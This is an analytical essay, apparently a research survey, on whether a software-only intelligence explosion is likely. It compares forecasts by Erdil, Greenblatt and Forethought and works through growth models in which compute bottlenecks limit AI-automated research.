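# Is a software-only intelligence explosion unlikely by default? Past automation, growth models and current evidence

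## What would count as a software-only or a software-biased intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence improves faster and faster because AI systems do the work of improving AI. In the software-only version, the stock of computer chips stays the same, and all the gains come from algorithms, data, training methods and the programs built around a model. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether software improvements alone could sustain this acceleration. The answer matters for timing because a new chip factory takes years to build, while a company can start using better software almost immediately.

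In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. "Machines" covers both chips and programs, and some of the first mathematical models of this loop focused on chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec with models in which AI labour speeds up Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a chip can do.

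In a 2010 talk, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg asked whether hardware or missing ideas would hold up the first human-level AI. Sandberg summarised their argument in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the limit, the first such system will use nearly all the computing power its builders can afford. Little will remain for running extra copies, and the explosion can at first go no faster than chips improve. If missing ideas are the limit, chips will keep improving in the meantime, and whoever finally has the ideas will also have enough spare hardware to run many copies at once. They used "software-limited" to describe the wait before human-level AI, so the term doesn't directly address whether software alone could drive an explosion afterwards. Their argument does, however, consider how much an explosion could achieve with the chips that exist when it starts.

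### What AI progress is made from

Cognitive labour is the thinking work of research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides it roughly between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code, monitor the runs and look for bugs. People used to do all of this, but AI systems now do a growing share, most visibly in coding.

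Computing power, or compute, has several uses. Training compute builds a model, experiment compute tests research ideas, and inference compute runs finished models, including any that are working as researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments took the other 90%. It matters which kind of compute an author means. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models only inference compute, and says his results therefore cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would stop an explosion.

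Data is harder to classify. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) counts techniques for getting good data as software, along with basically everything else that is not raw hardware. Yet data also seems like a separate input, because nobody can get more internet text by thinking harder. The classification matters because Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most of what researchers measure as software progress is really better data.

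### Once round the loop

Suppose a researcher halves the compute needed to run a model that can do AI research, without making it less capable. The company can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same inference chips. If another researcher halves the compute needed for training, the company can also train a better AI researcher on the chips it already has.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if AI systems could do expert research, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. The paper puts OpenAI's capacity at around ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million. The estimate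 allows for a tenfold error in either direction and assumes that a system with expert ability would cost no more to run than today's systems do.

This workforce proposes changes, writes the code and runs the tests, and then the company trains the next model, which currently takes about three months. The second round starts with a bigger workforce but a harder problem, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. It is faster than the first only if the workforce grows by more than the difficulty does. Researchers usually summarise this with a number called the returns to software research, or r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest model, each doubling arrives sooner than the last if r is above 1 and later if r is below 1.

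AI research is fully automated when AI systems can do every task that human AI researchers do. This would complete the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, but it would not guarantee that progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues criticise Good for writing that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, because diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent one even if AI research were fully automated.

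### The strict definition, and what it leaves out

A software-only intelligence explosion, strictly defined, is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress driven by software improvements while the stock of compute stays fixed. In the strictest version, Tadepalli fixes both compute and the number of human researchers, then asks whether the growth rate of AI technology (the percentage gain per year) keeps rising as the technology advances. A growth rate that rises for a while and then stops rising does not qualify.

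Cunningham and colleagues call roughly this idea "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. The two conditions coincide in Tadepalli's model, but Ord shows that they don't in general, because growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. The older phrase "recursive self-improvement" is more ambiguous. The AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) notes that some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth or fully autonomous progress.

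The fixed stock of compute is a hypothetical, used to ask whether the loop would keep accelerating if chip deliveries stopped. Eth and Davidson expect hardware to keep growing. Greenblatt and Mallen, two AI safety researchers who prefer the term "software-only singularity", also define it with compute held fixed, and Greenblatt adds that one could be feasible while the developer buys "tons more hardware".

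"Keeps rising" cannot mean forever. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits. Applying the definition to the real world therefore requires specifying how long the acceleration must last. Greenblatt requires a gain of more than 500-fold above trend, or roughly five years of algorithmic progress. This threshold is somewhat arbitrary, as any other would be.

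The invented figures below give the number of times software efficiency doubles in each year if the chips stay the same and AI systems take over the research at the start of year 1. The starting pace is realistic enough, since Eth and Davidson put the recent doubling time at about six months.

| Pattern | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential growth | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
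| One-time speed-up | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Burst that fades | 2 | 14 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 |

Under steady exponential growth, two doublings a year multiply efficiency about a thousandfold over the five years. This does not meet the definition because the growth rate never changes, though many people would call it explosive. In the one-time speed-up, the arrival of AI researchers doubles the pace to four doublings a year, where it stays. Even maintaining that pace takes a fairly strong feedback loop, since ideas keep getting harder to find. If r is below 1, the pace would fall.

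The burst that fades resembles what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others. The parts it is better at improve quickly until the slower parts limit overall progress, or until the fast-improving parts reach a ceiling. They give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips. If kernels are 50% efficient today, their efficiency can at most double.

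Looser tests would count this burst as an explosion. Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), ask whether more than three years of AI progress will fit into less than one. Fourteen doublings equal seven years of software progress at the old pace. Even if growing compute had supplied half of all AI progress until then, they would equal three and a half years of overall progress, which is enough to pass. By the same calculation, the accelerating row does not pass until year 4. Chan and colleagues use a similar test, years of advances in "months or less". They consider self-sustaining acceleration necessary for this, which seems too strong, since a large enough jump would also produce years of advances in months. They do say that a precise test still has to be worked out.

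The burst may well matter more than the accelerating row to someone worried about the consequences. By the end of year 3, it has gained 25 doublings since AI took over research, against 17 for the accelerating row. Greenblatt and Mallen make the related point that a one-time acceleration might be enough to carry AI past a dangerous level of capability. The strict definition identifies a mechanism but is a poor guide to how much progress would happen in the first few years.

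### Complements, substitutes and bottlenecks

In a bakery with one oven, a second baker helps, and perhaps a third, because some can shape loaves while others mix dough. A twentieth would just wait for the oven. Bakers and ovens are complements, which means that a shortage of one limits how much bread the bakery can make, however many it has of the other. Here the oven is the bottleneck. A kneading machine and a pair of hands are substitutes, because enough of one makes up for a lack of the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

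In a software-only intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers multiplies while the supply of compute stays fixed. If cognitive labour and experiment compute are complements, a shortage of chips will eventually hold back even a few million AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), conclude that σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs, "crucially affects the plausibility" of such an explosion.

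Software progress could speed up greatly even if research labor and compute are complements. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that, under one assumption about how strongly the two depend on each other, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold. That could easily meet the looser tests for an intelligence explosion, but it would still fail the strict one because ideas are getting harder to find. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need and could continue to do so. How much this helps depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, which is still unresolved.

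Tasks can be bottlenecks, just as inputs can. Toner and colleagues cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that speeding up one part of a system is limited in its overall effect by the time the other parts take. If AI makes nine-tenths of a research project instantaneous and people must do the remaining tenth at their old speed, the project goes ten times faster, and further improvements to the automated part can't speed it up any more.

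### When software leads but compute has to grow

"Software-biased intelligence explosion" has no standard definition, but it fits an acceleration that comes mostly from software improvement and also needs growth in compute to sustain it. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) presents the closest published view, that compute and data must grow alongside research effort if rapid progress is to last. But Erdil is describing broad automation that speeds up growth across the whole economy, and he does not claim that software would supply most of the gain. His test for a software-only explosion is whether algorithmic progress becomes ten times faster for at least a few consecutive months while compute stocks no more than double.

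A software-only intelligence explosion would be hard to distinguish from a software-biased one in practice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, sketches a rapid scenario in which a software feedback loop runs while training compute grows 2.5-fold a year, or about 1.3 doublings. If software efficiency doubled five times in the same year, software would account for most of the progress, but we could not tell from these figures whether the five doublings would have happened without the growth in compute.

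Software progress may depend on growing compute. According to Erdil, most of the important software innovations seem to work only at large compute scales. Epoch AI likewise suggests that a few scale-dependent changes may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. These innovations count as software progress, even though growing compute made them useful. A software-biased explosion could therefore look like a software-only one until the supply of new chips slowed.

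Davidson, Rose Hadshar and MacAskill, in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), distinguish three types by which AI-driven improvements they need. A software explosion needs only better software. An AI-technology explosion also needs AI to design better chips, and a full-stack explosion needs AI and robots to build more chips as well. The delays get longer with each type: months to train a new model, many months to get a new chip design into production, and years to build new factories.

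Their software explosion is the same as the software-only explosion. The software-biased case has no single counterpart, because it requires compute to grow but doesn't specify how. If the growth comes from AI-designed chips, it is an AI-technology explosion in which software contributes most of the progress, and if it comes from robot-built factories, it is a full-stack one. But a company might instead sell access to its models and spend the revenue on more chips that people designed and built, which fits none of the three types. Cunningham and colleagues include this revenue loop in their model and regard it as self-evident that it already operates inside individual AI firms.

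## The argument for doubt by default, and the probabilities people give

In April 2025, Erdil put the chance of a software-only explosion within ten years at about 10%. His essay is the fullest short statement of the case for doubt, but he calls its arguments "not very strong" and thinks that if they fail, an explosion is about as likely as not. Others who have studied the question give figures of 50% or 60%. These estimates are weaker evidence than measurements, and most of their value lies in the reasons behind them.

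The sceptical argument has four premises. Erdil supplies the first three.

1. **The whole job of an AI researcher is hard to automate.** Real workplaces are messy, and people who think of research as writing code and interpreting results leave much of the mess out. Erdil therefore doesn't expect AI research to be much easier to automate than remote work in general.
2. **Software research also needs experiments and data.** If cognitive labour grew enormously while compute and data stayed much the same, Erdil expects that the shortage would make any acceleration fizzle.
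3. **Many software gains appear only at large scale.** Software progress might therefore slow down once compute stops growing.
4. **Nothing like an explosion followed earlier automation.** Computers took over calculation and compilers took over the writing of machine code, but research did not run away as a result.

### Which premises are enough alone

An explosion has to overcome all of the first three obstacles, so a sceptic needs only one of them to hold, though it must hold in a strong form.

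If nobody automates AI research in the next decade, the loop cannot close in that decade, regardless of compute. Erdil's version of the first premise is weaker. He expects AI to master research at about the same time as other remote work, which would delay the loop but not prevent it. By then, a growing economy would be paying for many more chips, so any explosion that followed would not be driven by software alone. Once AI systems can do all of the research, though, the first premise is no longer a reason for doubt.

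The second premise is enough on its own only if a shortage of compute limits progress early. Even the 30-fold ceiling that Forethought calculated is well above the tenfold acceleration in Erdil's test. To make that acceleration unlikely, a shortage of experiments or data would have to cap the speed-up below tenfold.

The third premise needs a similar qualification. Some algorithms work only on huge clusters, but the largest AI companies already have huge clusters. With a fixed stock of chips, they would keep the algorithms that work at today's scale and lose those that would have become useful at the next scale up. If most future gains depend on that larger scale, the premise is enough by itself. Otherwise, it is a reason to lower forecasts that extrapolate from past progress. Davidson and Houlden of Forethought make this adjustment, cutting their estimate of r from about 3 to 1.7 because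 researchers with a fixed stock of hardware could not get the easy gains that each new scale used to make available.

The fourth premise affects only how likely an explosion seems before anyone looks at the details, so it cannot rule one out. Even that effect depends on how closely earlier automation resembles the automation of AI research. Earlier tools took over part of the work and left people the parts the tools couldn't do. That gives some support to the first premise, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when no work is left for people.

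Erdil's two probabilities also imply how much he trusts his arguments. Suppose the chance of an explosion is 50% if all three arguments fail and close to zero if at least one holds. An overall figure of 10% then means he is about 80% confident that at least one holds. That is compatible with the arguments being "not very strong", because if they are independent, each needs only a 42% chance of being right. But the second and third are not independent, since both depend on a shortage of compute. If those two are either both right or both wrong, there are in effect two separate arguments, and each needs about a 55% chance.

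### Messy research and scarce chips

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, defends versions of the first two premises in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025). He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which automation eventually speeds up AI research a hundredfold or more.

Lambert says that good researchers explore the data, build intuitions and sometimes launch a large training run on little more than a hunch, while AI systems are getting better at using rapid trial and error to raise narrow scores. He gives an example from Tülu 3, a project he worked on, in which a small dataset meant to teach a model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He describes this as a lucky find, and an AI system working to raise one particular score might never have made it.

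Lambert also doubts that the leading companies would give AI researchers billions of dollars' worth of compute when it is so scarce. If a little more research compute produced extremely rapid progress, he argues, these companies would already give serving customers a much lower priority. He expects AI to make research easier and faster, but he doesn't expect an autonomous take-off for at least a few years.

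Greenblatt replied in the Interconnects comments that *AI 2027* already allows for much of this. In its scenario, AI systems that can do all of the engineering speed up research only fivefold, and Greenblatt expects closer to threefold. Larger speedups require systems that beat people at all of AI research, including the messy work with data. He guesses that people working without AI help, on a fixed stock of compute, would need three to ten years to get from the first kind of system to the second. One of his reasons is that the field took only about ten years to get from AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, to GPT-4. Another is that companies can train AI systems on parts of the job that seem to need intuition, such as predicting how a training run will turn out.

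On scarce chips, Greenblatt points out that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance already falls by a factor of 9 to 40 each year. If AI researchers could make it fall much faster, they would save more compute than they used. He accepts that companies' current choices are some evidence against very high returns to research, but thinks the returns could be quite different after full automation.

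This reply mainly assumes AI systems that can cope with the messiness of research, so the dispute comes back to whether and when such systems will exist. Growing compute drove much of the progress from AlexNet to GPT-4, as Greenblatt says himself, so that period is a poor guide to progress with fixed compute. His point about running costs is stronger, because it gives a company a good reason to fund AI researchers even when chips are scarce, but only if those researchers make the rapid progress that Lambert doubts.

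Greenblatt made the case again in a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ryan Greenblatt*). Patel asked why, if clever research matters so much, the training method behind reasoning models arrived only when companies had vast amounts of compute. Greenblatt answered that researchers could probably have got interesting results years earlier with GPT-3. He said that bugs and badly chosen settings held them back, and that plentiful compute later let them succeed despite such mistakes. If he is right, better labour could have replaced some of the compute. He also thinks AI systems are most likely to struggle with decisions about very large experiments when a company gets only a few tries.

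They disagreed about data too. Patel thinks that material from human experts underlies most of today's progress. Greenblatt replied that AI companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel answered that oil is only 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. That is a fair objection, since a cheap input can still be essential. Greenblatt's better argument is that training tasks have improved mostly because researchers now know which tasks to build, and use AI labour to build them. Patel had long been sceptical of an explosion, but he concluded that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that such a speed-up was plausible.

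### What "by default" means

Both sides want their view to be treated as the default. Erdil complains that people in AI often treat very short timelines as a "default position" and expect everyone else to argue against them. The philosopher Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), puts the burden of proof on the people who predict an explosion.

Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will grow faster and faster until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. A software-only explosion need not go nearly that far, but it has to happen without better chips, which the claim he disputes allows. He calls that claim extraordinary, meaning that it has a low prior probability (the probability someone gives it before considering the evidence offered for it), and says that it needs extraordinary evidence. Anyone who accepts the low prior must also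 accept the demand for strong evidence, so the main question is why the prior should be low.

His other arguments help answer that. Good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, and resources and physical laws set limits. One of his examples of the first problem is drug research, where a billion dollars produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He also observes that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Rapid growth also often stops. For example, a well-known model from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

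Thorstad finds the opposing arguments weak. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that more intelligent designers build proportionately better machines, and cited the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad objects that this is one observation, from a time before people had made the easy discoveries in computing. That is a good objection to Chalmers, but not to the newer argument based on r, which already allows for ideas getting harder to find.

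A forecaster has to give a probability even when both sides have argued badly, so the burden of proof can't settle a forecast the way it can settle a debate. Forecasters usually start with a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one. One candidate is rapidly growing industries. Erdil notes that the revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly, though he uses this to forecast AI revenue, not software progress. Another candidate is the world economy over the very long run. Its growth rate has risen a great deal, so a forecaster who starts there could find another acceleration much less surprising.

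Under a rule from the mathematician Laplace, something that has failed to happen in n similar cases has a probability of 1/(n + 2) in the next one. The starting probability is about 8% for someone who counts ten earlier waves of research automation as similar, and 50% for someone who counts none because none automated the whole job. These figures are close to Erdil's 10% and the even odds he gives if his arguments fail, although he doesn't derive his this way. The rule is too simple to rely on, but it suggests that much of the dispute is about which past cases count.

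"Unlikely by default" makes most sense as a low starting probability that evidence about AI can raise. The lower the starting probability, the stronger the evidence needed. To move from 10% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is nine times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. To move from 1% to 50%, the evidence must be 99 times as likely. Calling the required evidence "extraordinary" seems fair for a forecaster who starts at 1%, but not for one who starts at 10%.

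The most useful evidence would test the premises directly. If AI systems chose and completed whole research projects as well as the best people do, that would undermine the first premise. Faster software progress at a company whose experiment compute had stopped growing would undermine the second. If the same company added a huge amount of AI labour and its progress barely changed, the sceptics would have a strong case. Rising benchmark scores are weaker evidence than they appear because, as Lambert points out in Interconnects, companies treat the popular benchmarks as training goals and buy data that closely resembles them.

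### The stated probabilities side by side

| Who and when | Figure | Exact event | What the figure takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, April 2025 | About 10% | Within a decade, algorithmic progress becomes ten times faster for at least a few consecutive months while compute stocks no more than double | Nothing; AI research may not be automated by then |
| Greenblatt, early 2025 | About 50% | A software-only explosion is feasible, with gains more than 500-fold above trend | Nothing about whether or when a company carries it out |
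| Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, August 2025 | About 60% | After the first jump from automation, software progress keeps getting faster, at least initially | Full automation of AI research; fixed compute |
| The same | About 60% | Software alone delivers more than three years of AI progress in under one year | The same |
| The same | About 20% | Software alone delivers more than ten years of AI progress in under one year | The same |
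| Greenblatt, Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026 | Median of four or five years | Amount of AI progress in a single year once AI systems match top human experts at AI research | Full automation of AI research |

Much of the gap between Erdil's 10% and Davidson and Houlden's 60% comes from the differences shown in the last column. Davidson and Houlden measure from the point when a company has replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They assume that the company never pauses to check safety or legal risks. They also set σ for labour and compute at 1, which many sceptics would consider too high.

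Erdil's figure allows for the possibility that full automation doesn't arrive in time. He gives about a 30% chance that all remote work, including AI research, will be automated within ten years. If an explosion requires full automation, his figures imply that the chance of one once AI research is automated is no more than about a third. Combining his 30% with the 60% for three years of progress in one gives 18% for the decade, which is less than twice Erdil's figure, although the 60% alone is six times as large. The combined figure would be higher if AI research turned out to be easier to automate than other remote work.

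The events differ as well. Suppose software progress ran at ten times its old pace for three months and then returned to normal. Those three months would contain two and a half years of software progress, which would pass Erdil's test but fail Davidson and Houlden's three-year test. They attribute half of recent AI progress to compute, so three years of AI progress from software alone means six years of software progress. A steady sevenfold pace for a whole year would pass their test but fail Erdil's.

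In Forethought's model, the first jump from automation makes software progress eight times faster at the median. If the pace stayed there for a year, it would deliver four years of AI progress with no further acceleration. The 60% probability of three years of progress in one therefore includes cases without a software-only explosion in the strict sense. The 60% probability that progress keeps getting faster is closer to the probability of a strict explosion. But at the median value of r, which is 1.2, progress in the model speeds up for a while and then slows once training efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten.

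Erdil's test also isn't strictly software-only. If compute grows fourfold a year, the stock doubles in six months, so a burst of three or four months could pass the test while chip deliveries continued as usual. Greenblatt's 50% is his probability that an explosion is feasible. A feasible explosion might still not happen, for instance because the companies that could start one decided not to.

Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". Their estimate of the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from about 20% to about 30% when they assume a higher r, more room for software to improve, and AI that gradually speeds up research before full automation.

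The forecasts are not independent either. The estimate of r in Forethought's paper starts from work by Epoch AI, where Erdil was a researcher. He helped to estimate how fast software efficiency improves and came to think that the field understands the concept poorly. Greenblatt gave feedback on Forethought's paper. Agreement among people this closely connected is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be, and their disagreements are mostly about how to interpret the same evidence.

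In 2026, forecasters revised their dates more than their probabilities. Neither Erdil nor Davidson and Houlden appear to have published a new probability. Greenblatt's median of four or five years doesn't replace his earlier 50%, because the two estimates refer to different events. The median does imply that he thinks three years of progress in one year is more likely than not, which puts him close to Davidson and Houlden.

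The clearest change is that forecasters now expect automation sooner. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%, because AI systems had done much better than he expected on very long programming tasks whose results are easy to check. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough at software engineering that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work.

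Earlier dates don't directly change the figures that already assume full automation. They are a reason to raise Erdil's 10%, because earlier automation leaves more of his decade for an explosion. But the same evidence gives some support to his first premise. Redwood Research's post also reports that AI systems have poor judgement in many domains, and that their judgement is improving much more slowly than their ability to carry out long tasks. Greenblatt thought that, at the current rate, AI was still at least several years from matching the research taste of top human experts.

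## Growth models with fixed computing power

Growth models assume that AI already matches the best human researchers and that the stock of chips is fixed. They then predict whether progress would speed up or slow down. Cunningham and colleagues and Forethought both start from an equation that economists have used since the 1990s to describe innovation in general.

### The basic model

Let A be the level of software, measured so that doubling A helps research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers a company can run. Let R be research effort. Software then improves at the rate

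dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double daily progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number multiplies progress by only 1.52, because some researchers pursue the same ideas. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, δ · R^λ · A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and the team stays the same size, this rate falls by a factor of 1.41 each time software doubles.

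A company that relies on people can keep software growing steadily only by adding enough effort for R^λ to rise as fast as A^β. Software then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of effort. This ratio is r, the returns to software research, and it can be estimated from history by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort.

After full automation, the software itself supplies the research effort. On a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers is proportional to A, so A can replace R in the equation. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1.

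Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2. When software doubles, the workforce doubles and gets 1.52 times as much done. The next doubling needs 1.41 times as much work, so it takes about 0.93 times as long as the last one. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8, and the next doubling needs 1.68 times as much work and takes about 1.11 times as long.

These small differences compound. After ten doublings, the pace has doubled in the first case and fallen to about a third of its starting level in the second. In the first case, the model also predicts infinitely many doublings in a finite time, about 15 months if the first doubling takes a month. This suggests that the model leaves something out.

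The basic model also assumes that better algorithms turn into more research labour one for one. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption and multiply r by two other numbers: the percentage gain in AI capabilities from a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency, and the percentage gain in research effort from a 1% gain in capabilities. Progress accelerates if the product of all three is above 1. In the basic model, the two added numbers multiply to 1, so r only has to be above 1. If they multiplied to 0.7, r would have to be above 1.43 for progress to accelerate.

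An extension in the same paper treats reducing the computing power needed to train models and reducing the computing power needed to run them as separate lines of research that help each other. More capable models find ways to run models with less computing power, which frees computing power to run more AI researchers who work on training. This second loop adds to the first, so the two together can produce acceleration when the first alone would not.

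### Adding experiments that need chips

The basic model has no experiments in it. To add them, economists usually combine cognitive labour L and experiment compute K in a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution:

R = [γ · K^ρ + (1−γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and with equal weights on K and L the formula simplifies to 2/(1/K + 1/L). If K and L both start at 1, a thousand times as much labour with the same compute raises research effort from 1 to 1.998, and no amount of labour can raise it to 2.

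The same thing happens whenever σ is below 1. As L grows, its term in the formula shrinks towards zero, and the fixed compute term sets a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

| σ | Ceiling on research effort | Ceiling on the pace from extra effort, if λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times | 64 times |
| 1 | none | none |

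The last column is lower because duplicated work wastes some of the extra effort. Davidson, in Forethought's April 2025 note on compute bottlenecks, leaves out λ and applies the ceiling directly to the pace of progress, which gives him a 30-fold maximum at a σ of 0.83. Since λ is a penalty for working in parallel, leaving it out is reasonable if the AI researchers are mainly smarter or faster, but overstates the maximum if they are mainly more numerous.

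Any ceiling on research effort, however high, rules out a software-only explosion in the strict sense. Once research effort stops rising, the growth rate is proportional to A^(−β), so it falls with every further improvement. In the row where σ is 0.83, with β at 0.5, extra effort can speed up progress at most eightfold, while the growing difficulty of research slows it by a factor of the square root of A. After six doublings, when software is 64 times better, progress is no faster than at the start.

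In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu derive the exact conditions for acceleration. If σ is above 1, labour can eventually substitute for extra compute, and the condition is the basic one, λ > β. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is (1−γ)λ > β. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find. They consider this fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion.

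When σ is 1, fixed compute imposes no ceiling, but it can still prevent an explosion. With equal weights on compute and research labor, it cuts the effective λ from 0.6 to 0.3. If β is 0.5, r then falls from 1.2 to 0.6, which is too low for an explosion.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson cites economic estimates of σ from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap any speed-up at between 2-fold and 100-fold. Epoch AI had used 0.7, from American manufacturing, to argue that a software-only explosion could end very early. Forethought's note lists many reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research.

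Several of them concern whether the economic estimates apply at all. The estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would multiply labour by many factors of ten. They cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. They also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to find methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

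He is right that nobody should trust these estimates so far outside their range, but the uncertainty runs in both directions, since σ could also turn out to be lower when labour is extremely abundant. The long-run evidence is also weaker than it looks. It comes from economies where the stock of machines kept growing, so it can't show how production responds when one input never grows.

Davidson also mentions a thought experiment in which an unlimited number of AI researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so that thinking replaces experiments entirely. He doesn't suggest this is practical. It seems especially unhelpful for AI researchers because they run on chips themselves and would use far more compute imagining an experiment than running it.

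#### Smaller and cheaper experiments

His most important reply is that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments with models of a given capability. Each doubling of software then doubles both inputs to research, so research effort also doubles and the ceiling disappears. The condition for acceleration is again λ > β.

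The difficulty is that researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu write the number of these near-frontier experiments as x times research compute divided by training compute. Better algorithms make both kinds of compute more effective by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. The factor x accounts for extrapolation from smaller experiments. If experiments a thousandth of the full size are enough, x is 1,000. A larger x means more experiments, but as long as x is constant, its size doesn't change the conditions for an explosion.

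Davidson answers that AI researchers might learn from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of a company's compute, which would mean that x keeps rising. But x would have to rise quickly. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then once labour is abundant, the size of a useful experiment relative to the largest training run would have to shrink by more than 44% every time software doubled. After ten doublings, it would be more than 300 times smaller.

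One reason to doubt that this could go on for long is that small experiments could easily miss breakthroughs that pay off only at large scale. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, discusses such breakthroughs. Its examples are the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models, and mixture of experts, which uses only part of a model for each word.

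Davidson also answers that the argument from near-frontier experiments implies that algorithmic progress should already have slowed, and it hasn't. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. Continued progress despite this fall is good evidence against the extreme view that progress is impossible without more near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence about progress with fixed compute, because researchers could work at a larger scale every year.

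#### Better use of experiments

Abundant labour could also get more out of each experiment. AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, design them better, catch bugs beforehand and stop failures early. This seems likely to help, but the gains end once no compute is wasted. If three-quarters of experiment compute is wasted today, eliminating the waste would make research four times as productive, but this gain could not be repeated. Davidson's imagined sceptic similarly argues that after a company has fully optimised its experiments, it still needs more of them as ideas get harder to find.

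#### Implied maximum speeds

Davidson works backwards to σ by asking how much faster software would improve if a company suddenly had trillions of superintelligent researchers and no extra chips. He finds a maximum speed-up below 10-fold implausible and one below 30-fold fairly implausible, so he rejects nearly all of the economic estimates and thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

This judgement rests on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers about a situation none of them has seen. He accepts that a sceptic could insist that the maximum is low. Even if his judgement is right, the argument is better support for a large one-time speed-up than for self-sustaining acceleration.

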